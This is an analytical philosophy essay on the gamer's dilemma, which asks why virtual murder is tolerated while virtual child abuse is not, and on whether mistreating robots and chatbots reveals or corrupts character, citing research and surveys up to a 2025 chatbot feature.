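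Ordinary play is a much weaker sign, because people play violent games for many reasons and most players are like Colin and Ruth. Hurting an animal is a stronger sign, since the animal really suffers and the person can see that. Kant believed that hurting animals also makes people worse, but this is harder to test than the effect of games, because researchers can't ethically assign people to hurt animals, whereas Kühn could randomly assign people to play *Grand Theft Auto* for two months.

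## Why virtual murder is tolerated and virtual child abuse is not

Most people don't much mind Colin stabbing a flower seller to save eleven seconds, but they would strongly object if he played a game in which his character sexually abused a child. The child would be no more real than the flower seller. In 2009 Morgan Luck asked what could justify the difference, and philosophers have argued about his puzzle, the gamer's dilemma, ever since. The dilemma is a good test of the corruption argument because neither act has a victim. If the two acts deserve different verdicts, the player's character is an obvious place to look for the reason.

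### Three claims that can't all be true

Luck defines virtual child abuse in the same way as virtual murder. A player directs an adult character to do something to a child character that would be sexual abuse if the game were real. The computer controls the child, and the makers of the game harmed no real children. In a later paper Luck sets out the dilemma as three claims:

1. It is morally permissible to commit virtual murder.
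2. Virtual child abuse does not differ from virtual murder in any way that would make only one of them permissible.
3. It is not morally permissible to commit virtual child abuse.

Each claim seems plausible, but at least one must be false. A player who defends virtual murder by saying that nobody really dies has to admit that nobody really suffers in virtual child abuse either. Philosophers "resolve" the dilemma by finding a relevant difference between the two cases and so rejecting the second claim, and "dissolve" it by rejecting the first or the third.

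The third claim can't cover every case. Luck imagines an official who has to play such a game to recommend an age rating for it, and who does nothing wrong by playing. Luck suggests limiting the dilemma, perhaps to players who treat the wrongdoing lightly, which the official presumably doesn't.

For years philosophers assumed that most people accept the first and third claims. Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma*, tested this by asking people to judge imaginary game scenarios that varied the act (murder or sexual abuse), the victim (adult or child) and how realistic the game was. According to Luck, participants found the virtual abuse less acceptable than the virtual murder in every condition, but they didn't think the murder was morally unproblematic.

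Luck sees two ways to read the survey result. People may think both acts are impermissible and virtual child abuse is worse, in which case they never accepted that virtual murder is permissible. Or they may think virtual murder is slightly wrong but still permissible, as many people think of a small lie. Hemmingsen (2024), in *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma*, concludes that the survey counts against a strong version of the dilemma, in which people find virtual murder acceptable and virtual child abuse unacceptable. The survey is compatible with a weaker version, in which they find virtual murder more acceptable. Even the weaker version needs explaining, since the usual defence of virtual murder, that it harms nobody, applies equally to virtual child abuse.

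Formosa and colleagues also found that in most conditions the victim's age made no significant difference. This suggests that the puzzle is less about children than about the contrast between killing and sexual violence, though age may still matter. Realism mattered in most conditions.

### Harm, enjoyment and vulnerable groups

Luck's original paper considered several possible differences between the two acts. The first was that society accepts virtual murder but not virtual child abuse. Danaher agrees with Luck that this deserves little attention, because societies have often accepted things that were wrong and condemned things that were harmless.

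Virtual child abuse might also be more likely than virtual murder to lead to the real act. That would be an excellent reason to treat them differently, because even a small increase in the risk of such a grave harm would matter. But research on violent games doesn't address this question, and no researcher could ethically assign people at random to play a game that simulates child abuse. People also condemn virtual child abuse without this evidence. If a study somehow showed that it made players slightly less likely to abuse children, few of us would conclude that enjoying it was unobjectionable. Allen Wood's objection to Kant, that the wrongness of torturing puppies shouldn't depend on its effects on the torturer, applies here too. The causal version of the corruption argument might one day help to justify our different verdicts, but it doesn't explain why we are already so confident of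 them.

A more promising difference is what the player enjoys. Players usually kill to win or to move the story on. Colin enjoys beating his record, and Ruth enjoys playing a villain. Luck reports Rami Ali's suggestion that child abuse, by contrast, is typically an end in itself. It is hard to think what a player would enjoy about virtual child abuse apart from the abuse. Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, whom Luck quotes, argues that virtual child abuse typically "implies antisocial desire whereas virtual murder does not". This is the version of the corruption argument on which play reveals character, and it explains well why parents wouldn't want such a player as a babysitter.

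The difficulty is that players' motives vary for both acts. Derek stabs the flower seller because he enjoys imagining his colleague's death, and the fact that he is playing at murder gives us no reason to think his motive is innocent. Now suppose a designer added virtual child abuse to a competitive game and awarded points for it. Most people would be appalled even by a player who cared only about the points and had no desire to abuse anyone. We could ask why he plays this game when thousands of others offer points, as Bartel asks of people who play games that are effigies of hated groups. That is a fair question, but he might have an ordinary answer, such as that all his friends play it. We could then complain only that the act doesn't bother him, but the flower seller's pleas don't bother Colin either.

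Another proposed explanation is that virtual child abuse singles out a vulnerable group. But a game in which the player murders only children also singles them out, and a game featuring child abuse would be no better if it also included the abuse of adults. The survey's finding about age is also evidence against this explanation.

### Pornography and the meaning of images

In 2012 Bartel proposed a difference between the two that doesn't depend on the player's motive. As Danaher explains it, virtual murder isn't murder, but virtual child abuse is child pornography, because a sexual image of a child counts as such even if a computer produced it. So if child pornography is wrong, virtual child abuse is wrong too.

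The most serious objection to ordinary child pornography, however, is that people abuse real children to make it, and the game's makers have abused nobody. John Tillson, in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, points out that Bartel therefore still has to say what is wrong with the images when they harm no one. Some countries ban them anyway, but a ban doesn't explain why they are wrong. Luck and Nathan Ellerby replied in 2013 that Bartel had resolved the dilemma only in a limited sense. One limit is that a game could leave the act off screen and so contain no such image, but the player would still have chosen the act. Coghlan and Cox (2023), in *Between death and suffering*, report that Bartel later conceded the argument.

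The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2002 that virtual child pornography is wrong because it makes inequality sexually exciting, and so sets back women's efforts to achieve sexual equality. On this account the act has real victims, but they are women rather than children. Stephanie Patridge objected that our discomfort surely has something to do with children, so Levy's argument would justify that discomfort only by accident. Critics of Carruthers made the same complaint when he explained why throwing darts at a cat is wrong in terms of people's interests. Levy's argument would also apply to much pornography about adults, which is far more common and presumably does more to shape how men see women.

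Patridge proposes that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning", which a player can't cancel by saying he didn't mean anything by it. If a man dresses his character in the robes of the Ku Klux Klan and chases Black characters through a town, he can't make the scene innocent by explaining that he chose the robes because he likes the colour white. Anyone who understands the history of racist violence, and cares about it, will see what the scene means. On Patridge's view, a player has reason to avoid such games even if nobody else knows he is playing.

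This proposal helps the corruption argument because it identifies a fault in players who have no cruel desires. Someone who is not bothered by the robes may hate nobody, but he is insensitive to something he ought to notice. The proposal could also explain what is wrong with the player who cares only about his points.

But the proposal fits racist and sexist games better than virtual child abuse. Racist images get much of their force from contempt that many people have shared, and Patridge denied that our society has accepted norms that sexualise children. One could reply that the way magazines and advertisers treat teenage celebrities suggests otherwise. Even if that is right, her account doesn't distinguish murder from abuse, because a game about lynching involves murder and its meaning is as hard to dismiss as that of any other game.

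### Wrongs too grave for play

Luck now thinks the puzzle extends well beyond killing and child abuse, and beyond games. People happily sing along to the Beatles' "Maxwell's Silver Hammer", which is about a serial killer, but they would hesitate to sing a cheerful song about a child abuser. Hardly anyone objects when players of the fantasy game *Skyrim* steal valuable things from innocent characters, but many would object to a game that let players shout homophobic insults at gay characters.

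In 2022 Luck proposed that some wrongs are so grave that we shouldn't treat them lightly even in fiction. Coghlan and Cox reply that this leaves open what makes a fictional wrong grave. It can't simply be how bad the real act is, since murder is much worse than shouting an insult.

Coghlan and Cox look for the answer in the emotions that would be appropriate, or "fitting", for the player to feel about himself. Suppose a driver who is texting feels a bump and thinks he has run over a pedestrian. Remorse is fitting, but it stops being fitting when he gets out and finds that he hit a roll of carpet, because there is nobody to feel remorse about. For the same reason, a player shouldn't feel remorse for a virtual murder. But Coghlan and Cox think disgust can be fitting even when we know that nobody was harmed, as when we watch a fictional film scene of a cruel experiment on a dog. If a player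 controls the experimenter in a game, they argue, he should find himself repugnant. They conclude that, other things being equal, it is wrong to play a game in a way that makes profound self-repugnance fitting, whether or not the player feels any.

They think virtual child abuse makes it fitting and virtual murder need not, because death and suffering affect the imagination differently. Death deprives someone of everything, but being dead doesn't feel like anything, so we can't imagine the harm from the victim's side. We can vividly imagine the suffering that follows abuse. They don't claim that murder is the lesser wrong.

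Their best example is a mission in *Grand Theft Auto V* in which the player switches between two characters. As Trevor, the player tortures a helpless man for information. As Michael, the player uses the man's vague description to shoot a party guest who may well be innocent. Critics objected strongly to the torture but not in the same way to the shooting. This fits their account, and the victims' ages can't explain the difference, since both are adults.

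Still, many murders involve suffering that is easy to imagine. The flower seller begs for her life, and a murdered woman's children may grieve for decades. Coghlan and Cox observe that we tend to think about the bereaved when we try to convey how bad a death is. They can say that this suffering is not essential to murder, but then a player who lingers over it, like Simon, should find himself repugnant, and many ordinary games would have scenes that call for the same feeling. Our verdict on virtual child abuse also doesn't seem to depend on whether the story gives the child a painful future.

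It is also unclear why the disgust should attach to the player. Coghlan and Cox say that a repugnant act usually makes the person who orders it repugnant too. That is true of someone who orders a real assault, but we don't usually find a novelist repugnant for deciding that her villain will torture a prisoner. Playing a scene may differ from writing one, but that difference would need its own defence. Montefiore and Luck (2024) conclude in *The repugnant resolution* that the proposal doesn't resolve the dilemma.

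Coghlan (2025), in *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma*, has since suggested that "permissible" and "impermissible" are too thin to describe what happens in private play, and that we should ask whether a player keeps his integrity. Coghlan imagines a dedicated teacher playing a game called *Scourge of Students*, which rewards him for treating his pupils with contempt. He may feel that he is betraying something central to his life, while an accountant playing the same game finds it funny. This explains well why the same game sickens one player and amuses another. But it seems to give the wrong result for a player who has never cared about children, because he has no such commitment to betray. Coghlan can answer that integrity also depends on whether a person's commitments are worth having. However, caring about children is worth having because of what can happen to real children, so this answer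 would depend largely on their interests.

### Giving up one of the three claims

Other philosophers deny that there is a moral difference between the two. In *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, Ali argues that some virtual murders are impermissible and some virtual child abuse is permissible. He thinks people believe otherwise because they picture the two acts in different kinds of game. They imagine the murder in a story or a contest, where the player does what the game requires, and the abuse in an open simulation, where he could have done something else. Ali thinks a player may act wrongly if he goes out of his way to murder people in an open simulation, and may do nothing wrong if he is only following a story that requires an act of abuse but doesn't show it.

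Ramirez, in *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020), looks instead at how closely the simulation resembles the real experience. Two of his measures, as Coghlan and Cox report them, are how far the player sees and hears what the character would and how far the game's world follows the rules of ours. He thinks people object to virtual child abuse because they assume it would feel real, while most virtual murders don't feel real. Ali has since argued, in *The video gamer's dilemmas* (2022), that Luck's puzzle is three puzzles, depending on how much weight we give the fact that the act happens in a game and on what we mean by a virtual instance of it.

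Context matters, but it doesn't account for everything. Coghlan and Cox describe an imaginary game, devised by Thomas Montefiore and Paul Formosa, that has a murder mode and an abuse mode. At every level, the two modes match in story, realism and freedom of choice. Both are crude and give the player almost no choice at level one, and both are lifelike and open-ended by level ten. Montefiore and Formosa expect people to accept both modes at level one and reject both at level ten, but at some levels in between to accept the murder mode and reject the abuse mode. Neither Ali nor Ramirez can explain this narrower dilemma by a difference in context, because the context is the same in both modes.

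Montefiore and Formosa doubt that the remaining difference is moral. Luck explains that, in their view, games have long cast players as heroes who are right to shoot their enemies, and players have become so used to this that they accept unjustified killings too. Sexual violence has no such history in games. This explanation is plausible for shooting games, but it doesn't explain why people tolerate theft in *Skyrim* or sing about Maxwell. It also leaves open whether players are right to accept virtual murder or have just stopped noticing what is wrong with it.

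Tillson thinks that simulating any wrong is itself wrong to some extent, because it is disrespectful, and that we fail to notice this with murder because simulated violence has surrounded us since childhood. He points out that simulated torture, which most of us have seen less of, also strikes us as wrong. He admits that this kind of explanation can work the other way. Someone who thinks virtual murder and virtual child abuse are both permissible could say that a taboo has made us object to virtual child abuse more than we should.

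Tillson's positive argument begins with a student who builds detailed virtual models of his classmates and simulates seriously wronging them. Tillson thinks the student wrongs them even if they never find out, just as we can wrong people by ridiculing them behind their backs. He then varies the case step by step. The student swaps programs with a friend, so that each mistreats the other's classmates. A programmer does the same to people he has never met, and another does it to imaginary members of real groups, such as homeless people or immigrants. If all of these are disrespectful, Tillson argues, so is simulating a wrong to an imaginary human being, since humanity is also a group that matters morally. He extends the conclusion to zombies and aliens, and even to games about justified killing in the Second World War, because the player is not actually trying to win a war.

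The first case is convincing, but it resembles Derek's. A classmate who discovered the program could ask why they were chosen. The immigrant is imaginary and can't object, though real immigrants might reasonably feel insulted if the player picked her because she was an immigrant. When the victim is just a passer-by, nobody in particular has reason to feel insulted, so it is harder to see who is disrespected. Even if Tillson is right, his view explains only why both acts are wrong, not why one seems so much worse.

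Another response treats the difference as a fact about psychology. Hemmingsen reports a suggestion by Craig Bourne and Emily Caddick Bourne that players can make sense of the motives behind most murders in games, such as fear, greed and revenge, but not of sexual desire for a child. In *Players, Characters, and the Gamer's Dilemma* (2019), Bourne and Caddick Bourne approach the ethical difference through the way players engage with a game as a work of fiction. Rouillé's *Ludic resistance* (2024) borrows the idea of imaginative resistance, philosophers' term for the trouble readers have going along with certain stories. A reader will accept that a dragon can talk in a story, but may refuse to accept that a father was right to drown his baby because she was a girl. Rouillé thinks players resist some games in a similar way. Yee returned to imaginative resistance in November 2025.

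Resistance would explain why hardly anyone wants to play such a game, but it is less help in deciding whether the few who do want to play it act wrongly. Garry Young's theory, which Luck discusses, avoids this problem by holding that shared disapproval can itself make an act wrong within a society. But then interracial kisses in films would be wrong in a society that shared a horror of them, and the argument from social acceptability, which Luck dismissed, would be right.

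### What the player's character can explain

The constitutive version of the corruption argument does best with the dilemma, but only if we apply it to players rather than kinds of act. On that version, the wrongness of a virtual act depends on whether the player enjoys something vicious.

| What the player enjoys | Virtual murder | Virtual child abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an official rating the game) | No vice | No vice |
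| The score | No vice | No vicious pleasure, though he may be callous |
| The act itself, with nobody real in mind | Unclear, as with Simon | Probably vice |
| The thought of its happening to a real person | Vice, as with Derek | Vice |

The two acts get nearly the same verdict in each row, but their players are spread very differently across the rows. Most people who commit virtual murder want a score or a story, while almost anyone who seeks out virtual child abuse for its own sake belongs in the last two rows. Our different reactions therefore make good sense as judgements about who is likely to be playing, though they can be wrong about individual players.

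The verdicts in the third row differ because the players' enjoyment probably depends to different degrees on the victim being unreal. Simon might stop enjoying the game if he discovered that the flower seller was real. Sexual interest in an image of a child is less likely to depend on the child being imaginary, since the image presumably appeals to the player because it looks like a child. This isn't certain, and such a player might be as horrified as anyone by the thought of harming a real child. But if the image is a substitute for something that would be terrible for a child, his enjoyment is closer to Derek's than to Ruth's.

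This explanation doesn't support the third claim of the dilemma as Luck states it, because it condemns neither the official nor the pleasure of the player who wants only points. If we call that player callous, we need to explain why Colin isn't, and the most likely explanation is that we have got used to pretend killing. Tillson's suspicion about our tolerance of virtual murder is then hard to dismiss.

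It also commits us to condemning some players of ordinary violent games. Anyone who says that savouring simulated abuse is vicious, although no child is affected, can't excuse Derek by pointing out that no colleague is affected. The criticism also extends beyond games, since a man who spends his evenings savouring the same scenes in his imagination has the same fault. Anyone who thinks private thoughts are beyond moral criticism will find that hard to accept. It would be unfair to blame people merely for having desires they never chose, and a man who finds himself attracted to children and avoids everything that feeds the attraction may deserve a good deal of credit. The constitutive version can allow this, because on that view the fault lies in choosing to savour the desire.

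The explanation also relies on real victims, as in Derek's case. The player's pleasure is vicious because child abuse is terrible for children. If abuse never harmed anyone, enjoying a picture of it would not be vicious.

*The Permissible Play Principle* (2025), published in *Analysis*, considers a principle that might guarantee that we play permissibly even though the line between permissible and impermissible play is unclear. The paper starts from the fact that virtual rape seems wrong, as real rape is, while virtual theft may seem acceptable although real theft isn't. The most cautious policy would be never to do in a game what would be wrong outside it, but that would rule out stealing a dragon's gold, along with most crime stories. If the constitutive version is right, even a perfect list of forbidden acts would miss some of what matters, because Colin and Derek press the same buttons.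 A player who wants to be sure he is playing permissibly would have to ask what he is enjoying, which may be harder to answer correctly than which acts are forbidden.

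## Cruelty to robots and chatbots

In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of Spot, a four-legged robot that walks like a dog. To show how well Spot keeps its balance, a man kicks it hard in the side, and it stumbles but stays on its feet. The video has about 20 million views, and Sparrow was struck by how many of the comments expressed pity for the robot or called the kick cruel, though hardly anyone can have thought that Spot felt it.

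A video game player stabs by pressing a button, but the man in the video kicks the robot with the same motion he would use to kick a dog. The robot's stagger also makes people feel pity even when they know it is a machine. Still, the video is poor evidence of vice, because someone who kicks a robot to show that it can recover has about as little malice as Colin, who stabs the flower seller to save eleven seconds.

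### Three harder cases

Sparrow therefore describes people with worse reasons. One man owns a robot dog that looks much more real than Spot and can flinch, cower and cry out. He beats it in a growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Another man has a white robot butler, which he treats politely, and a black one, which he swears at and sometimes beats. In the last case, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects most people to find all this wrong, even if the men own the robots and you never hear about the replica.

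The butlers and the replica represent real people, as does Bartel's photograph of someone you hate. You would have good reason to feel insulted by the replica, so your former partner's character may not fully explain why the assault is wrong. Sparrow replies that your distress would be hard to understand unless the act were already wrong for some other reason. That seems right, but that reason could be that the assault expresses contempt for you in particular.

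The beaten dog is a better test of the corruption argument because it represents no particular animal. People also hit printers in rage, so rage alone doesn't make the man cruel. But if the dog's whimpering spurs him on, he is like Simon, who draws out the flower seller's begging with nobody real in mind. Sparrow argues that vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies, and that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot. As with Simon, this argument is convincing only if the man would enjoy it just as much with a real victim.

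### Darling's argument for protecting robots

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, bases her argument on what cruelty to robots may do to people. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) explores whether our tendency to project emotions onto robots could justify limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to animal abuse laws. According to Selinger, in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, Darling's main worry is that people could get used to mistreating humanlike machines. She takes the argument from Kant: "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons." She thinks the same is true of how we treat robotic companions.

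Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* sets out the argument in steps. The argument covers only robots that look and behave like sentient beings, so it excludes factory welding arms.

1. People who regularly treat such robots badly become more likely to treat human beings badly.
2. We ought to avoid doing things that make us more likely to treat human beings badly.
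3. So we ought to avoid treating such robots badly.

Writers who compare robots with animals usually have pets and working animals in mind. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) gives the example of a sheepdog that is both a family pet and a farm helper, much as a companion robot might be. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that the comparison misleads us about robots' moral status and about how the way we treat them affects the way we treat one another. A summary from the University of Bergen lists the similarities they accept. Robots and animals are both unlike us, people grow attached to both, and both can be trained to help and can do harm, but robots, unlike animals, do not suffer.

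Flattery answers that this difference doesn't affect the argument, because Kant's worry was that ignoring a dog's cries weakens our response to human ones. If a robot's cries trigger the same response, ignoring them might have the same effect.

The philosopher Paula Sweeney makes a more serious objection. We believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but we don't believe this of a robot. Beating a robot therefore doesn't teach a man to disregard pain, as beating a dog does, because he is disregarding only a noise. This is close to Nozick's point about baseballs.

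Flattery replies that such beliefs often have little effect on our feelings. In Darling's workshops, groups played with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs, for about forty-five minutes and were then told to hurt and destroy them. According to Flattery, every participant refused, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* reports that one reluctant man eventually struck a toy with a hatchet, and the room fell silent. Many people also expressed sympathy for hitchBOT, a simple hitchhiking robot, after somebody tore it apart in 2015.

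These cases show that people can pity things they know to be machines, but not that overriding this pity weakens it, or that people who stopped pitying robots would pity one another less. A medical student can get over her horror at operations without becoming callous, and the man with the hatchet may have learned only that his pity was misplaced. Flattery knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat human beings.

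If cruelty to lifelike robots is dangerous, one way to prevent it is to avoid making robots that seem to suffer. This consequence of the argument may be unwelcome to people who want to protect robots. Flattery accepts that the argument's supporters have some reason to minimize the number of such robots.

Sparrow doesn't rest his case on this causal claim, though he doesn't think it is false and points to advertising as a sign that fantasies influence behaviour. Academic and popular opinion has split into two camps over violent and sexual media, each scornful of the other, so an argument that depends on the claim will persuade only people who already believe it. But he warns roboticists against abandoning the claim altogether. If children can learn to look after a puppy by looking after a robot, people can presumably learn bad habits from robots too.

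### Whether anyone can be kind to a robot

Once the causal claim is set aside, Sparrow finds that he judges good and bad treatment of robots differently. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it gently. Sparrow sees nothing admirable in this, though we might expect it to show kindness if beating the robot shows cruelty. He concludes that our treatment of robots can show real vice but not real virtue.

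He offers two explanations. One is that we are rightly more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. Aristotle thought there were more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be ill than healthy, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be a sham. Overlooking vice also does more harm than overlooking virtue. If we overlook someone's kindness, she misses some praise, but if we overlook a man's cruelty, he may go on being cruel. We therefore judge an incompetent attempt at murder to be nearly as bad as murder, whereas a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes us wonder whether the person cared much about helping. Petting a robot raises the same doubt, because it can never do the robot any good.

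Sparrow admits that this explains only why we should admire the robot's owner less, not why we shouldn't admire her at all. His other explanation appeals to what Aristotle called practical wisdom, an understanding of the good life and of how the world works that enables someone to act well. Aristotle thought every virtue required it. A wise person knows that machines can't benefit from kindness, so she is kind to creatures that can. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, since a cruel man who misunderstands the world is less effective but still cruel.

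Sparrow makes two exceptions. Someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be thinking of real dogs, in which case the wince is evidence of a kind disposition. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal might also show it real kindness, though Sparrow thinks nobody can yet build a robot that would deceive a reasonable person for more than a moment.

The comparison with attempted murder is the weakest part of this account. Someone who attempts murder and fails believes he is killing somebody. The man with the baseball bat knows that his dog is a machine, so he isn't trying to hurt a real dog. He is closer to the player in case D than to the man in case C, who believed his neighbour was under the blanket. If he is cruel, it must be because of what he enjoys.

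Some of the asymmetry survives this objection. Derek spends his evenings savouring the thought of his colleague being stabbed, and we think worse of him for it. If another colleague spent his evenings playing a game in which he carries the same woman out of a burning building, we would hardly think better of him, especially if he never offered to help her at work. Wishing someone well counts for little if you could help her and don't, but relishing her suffering is ugly even if you never act on it.

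Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, challenges both of Sparrow's explanations. He argues that even if people are quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, this may be a mistake, and perhaps we should praise kindness more. Sparrow has a partial answer, because he gives a reason for the suspicion and doesn't just report it.

Coeckelbergh's objection about knowledge is harder to answer. Someone who does wrong without realising it isn't practising a vice. If nobody can be kind to robots because they feel nothing, it is unclear how anybody can be cruel to them. The robot's owner and the man with the bat may both understand what a robot is, so a lack of practical wisdom doesn't obviously distinguish them. Sparrow would say that the owner is substituting a representation for reality, but the man with the bat is doing the same.

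Coeckelbergh also suggests that simulated kindness could train real kindness, as a flight simulator trains pilots. A boy might practise on a robot puppy, knowing it is a robot, so that he will be gentle with a real one. Sparrow can accept this, since he allows that people could become kind by practising on robots. He only denies that the practice is itself kindness, just as using a flight simulator is not flying.

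Coeckelbergh points out that virtue ethics was supposed to let us judge how people treat robots without asking what robots are like. Sparrow brings that question back by insisting that kindness must benefit its recipient. Coeckelbergh's criticism is fair to anyone who wants an account based purely on the agent. But the question seems hard to avoid, since kindness and malice make sense only by reference to what is good or bad for someone else.

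### Surveys of robot abuse

Sparrow thought many people shared his intuitions, but regretted that he hadn't tested this. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested it in an online experiment with 146 American adults. They wrote forty short stories about people and robots, arranged in ten steps from very bad behaviour to very good. In one, a woman trips a cleaning robot and laughs when it falls. In another, a woman shares her umbrella with a robot that must not get wet. Each participant read four stories from the same step and rated how virtuous the person was, then how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was.

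Wang and colleagues concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty. If participants had condemned cruelty more strongly, a graph of the virtue ratings against the moral ratings would have fallen steeply at the cruel end and levelled off at the kind end. The study did not find this shape. The best-fitting curve was a cubic, which Wang and colleagues classed as symmetrical, but this is weak evidence because every cubic is symmetrical about some point, which need not be where blame turns into praise. Better evidence is that a quadratic curve, which can bend in the way Sparrow's view predicts, barely improved on a straight line. For courage, it raised the share of variation explained only from 0.489 to 0.492.

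The experiment has other weaknesses. The three questions about permissibility, rightness and praise were meant to measure one thing, but the answers to them were only weakly correlated. Their reliability score was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Both axes of the graph also record moral judgements by the same people. If participants gave little credit for kindness to robots, they could have marked it down on both scales, and the asymmetry would not have shown on the graph.

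Several stories also involve harm to people. In one, a man tampers with an industrial robot, which goes out of control, and a worker is injured. In other stories, the robots cry or express gratitude, so readers may have pictured machines with feelings, unlike those Sparrow was discussing. In the kindest story about courage, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm. She scored an average of 8.08 out of 10 for courage, slightly below the 8.69 for a man who pulls an armed attacker off a humanoid robot. With about fifteen people in each group, the gap may be chance, or some readers may have thought her reckless.

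Even a perfect survey couldn't show whether kindness to a robot is a virtue. If most people admired a man for apologising to a chair he had bumped into, we could still ask whether they were right. But survey results matter to Sparrow's argument because he writes mainly for people who share his intuitions. If few people do, his explanations have to persuade everyone else without relying on those intuitions.

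Other researchers have asked people why they disapprove of robot abuse. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long.

| Robot | What people did to it | Average anger reported by viewers | Common reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "spider" | Broke off its legs one by one | 3.04 | It is property and feels nothing |
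| Two-legged robot | Kicked and pushed it until it fell | 4.19 | The abuse shows what the abusers are like |
| Humanoid robot | Hit, shoved and taunted it | 4.12 | It is like abusing a living being |

Viewers were angrier about the two robots they rated as more humanlike. Webcam analysis of their faces found the most signs of anger in those who watched the two-legged robot. The reasons in the last column are less certain, because the paper describes the third robot as humanoid in some places and four-legged in others.

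Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, divided viewers by moral outlook. Those who put more weight on tradition, authority and loyalty tended to judge the abusers' decency, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Those who put more weight on care and fairness condemned the abuse more strongly and often discussed how attitudes to robots might change in future. The ages, videos and anger scores match those in the earlier paper, so both papers evidently report on the same 201 people, and this one doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings.

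The viewers gave all three versions of the corruption argument, though they didn't use the names. Some thought that people who mistreat robots would come to mistreat animals and people, which is the causal version. Others thought that such people probably already wanted to, which is the revealing version. One said it was "disrespectful to your own character/soul to emulate a bully", which is close to the constitutive version.

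The videos differed in more than how human the robots looked, so they don't establish that people start to care about an abuser's character when the victim looks human. The people who kicked the two more humanlike robots were laughing at them, while many viewers thought the spider's legs were being broken to test how well it could adapt. Viewers may have been responding to the laughter. If so, they were judging the abusers by what they enjoyed, as they should according to the constitutive version. Videos of a solemn engineer kicking the humanoid robot and of someone giggling while pulling legs off the spider would help to separate the two explanations.

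### Being obeyed

Few people will ever attack a robot with a baseball bat, but many may own one that obeys them. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue in *Sympathy for Dolores* that owning an obedient robot could also corrupt its owner. The title refers to a robot in the television series *Westworld*, where people pay to abuse lifelike machines.

A car obeys its driver without seeming to recognise him, but a social robot, which imitates companionship, appears to acknowledge its owner as a person and a master. People normally need some wisdom or expertise to hold authority and must answer for how they use it, whereas anyone can buy authority over a robot. The robot never questions its owner or objects to rudeness, and Cappuccio and colleagues fear that he will come to expect the same from people. They suggest that robot servants might corrupt a master even more than human slaves would,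 because a slave's presence ought at least to make the master feel questioned.

They also answer the objection that a sensible owner would know the difference between a robot and a person. On their view, habits form largely without reflection, so a man can know that his robot is a machine and still grow used to being obeyed. This is a better reply to Nozick's question than most, since people often pick up a tone of voice without noticing. But they admit that the evidence is sparse. Sheepdogs also obey and seem devoted, yet nobody thinks that shepherds are unusually overbearing. Perhaps this is because a dog, unlike a robot, gets hungry, falls ill and sometimes refuses.

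Unlike Sparrow, Cappuccio and colleagues believe that robots can help people cultivate virtues as well as vices, but they don't conclude that everyone must be gentle with robots. A worker whose job is to kick prototypes or dismantle old robots does nothing wrong by feeling no sympathy for them, because he has never had a social relationship with them. But when a child's parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog, Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that the parents might hold a funeral for it. The funeral need not be for the robot's sake, since a child who learns to stifle her grief may find it harder to grieve for a living pet.

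### Insulting a chatbot

Chatbots have no bodies to kick, but they can reply. In a video game, a writer composed the flower seller's pleas and Derek only pressed a button. A man who torments a chatbot has to find the words himself, notice which ones seem to hurt and choose the next accordingly, exactly as he would if he were tormenting a person by text message. If simulated cruelty can ever be practice for real cruelty, tormenting a chatbot is a likely example, which is a reason to look for evidence but doesn't replace it.

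Motives vary here as much as they do in games. A woman who swears at an airline's chatbot after it gets her request wrong for the fifth time is like someone thumping a vending machine. But she may not know whether a person is typing the replies. If she doesn't care, she resembles Flattery's Rhonda, who shoots at whatever crosses her land without checking what it is. She would then be at fault even if the replies came from software, because she was willing to abuse an airline employee.

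In their paper on chatbots, Miyahara and Shimizu doubt that we have a general duty to be considerate to a chatbot on the grounds that rudeness affects our character or reveals something about it. They propose that we need the practical wisdom to tell genuine company from artificial company and to respond to each appropriately. This fits the case of the woman with the airline's chatbot, since she owes an apology to an employee but not to a program. It also applies to a lonely father who cancels a visit to his son because his chatbot companion said it would miss him. The father is gentle and well-meaning, but his mistake hurts his son.

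Knowing that a robot or chatbot isn't a person doesn't make every response to it innocent. Suppose a man gives a chatbot his ex-wife's name and way of speaking, and spends his evenings making it beg. He can know he is talking to a chatbot and still enjoy her humiliation, as Derek enjoys his colleague's death.

### If there might be a victim

So far we have assumed that robots and chatbots feel nothing. If one of them were sentient, tormenting it would be wrong for the ordinary reason that it would suffer, and the corruption argument would at most add a further reason. Coeckelbergh notes that powerful people have often misjudged the needs of those they excluded, and thinks we should allow that we may be wrong about robots.

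In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could now end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. In its statement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, the company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had, or would ever have, any moral status. It described the feature as a precaution with little downside in case they could have welfare, and reported that in testing Claude Opus 4 had shown apparent distress when users kept seeking harmful content. The model is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort or at the user's request, and not when somebody may be in imminent danger.

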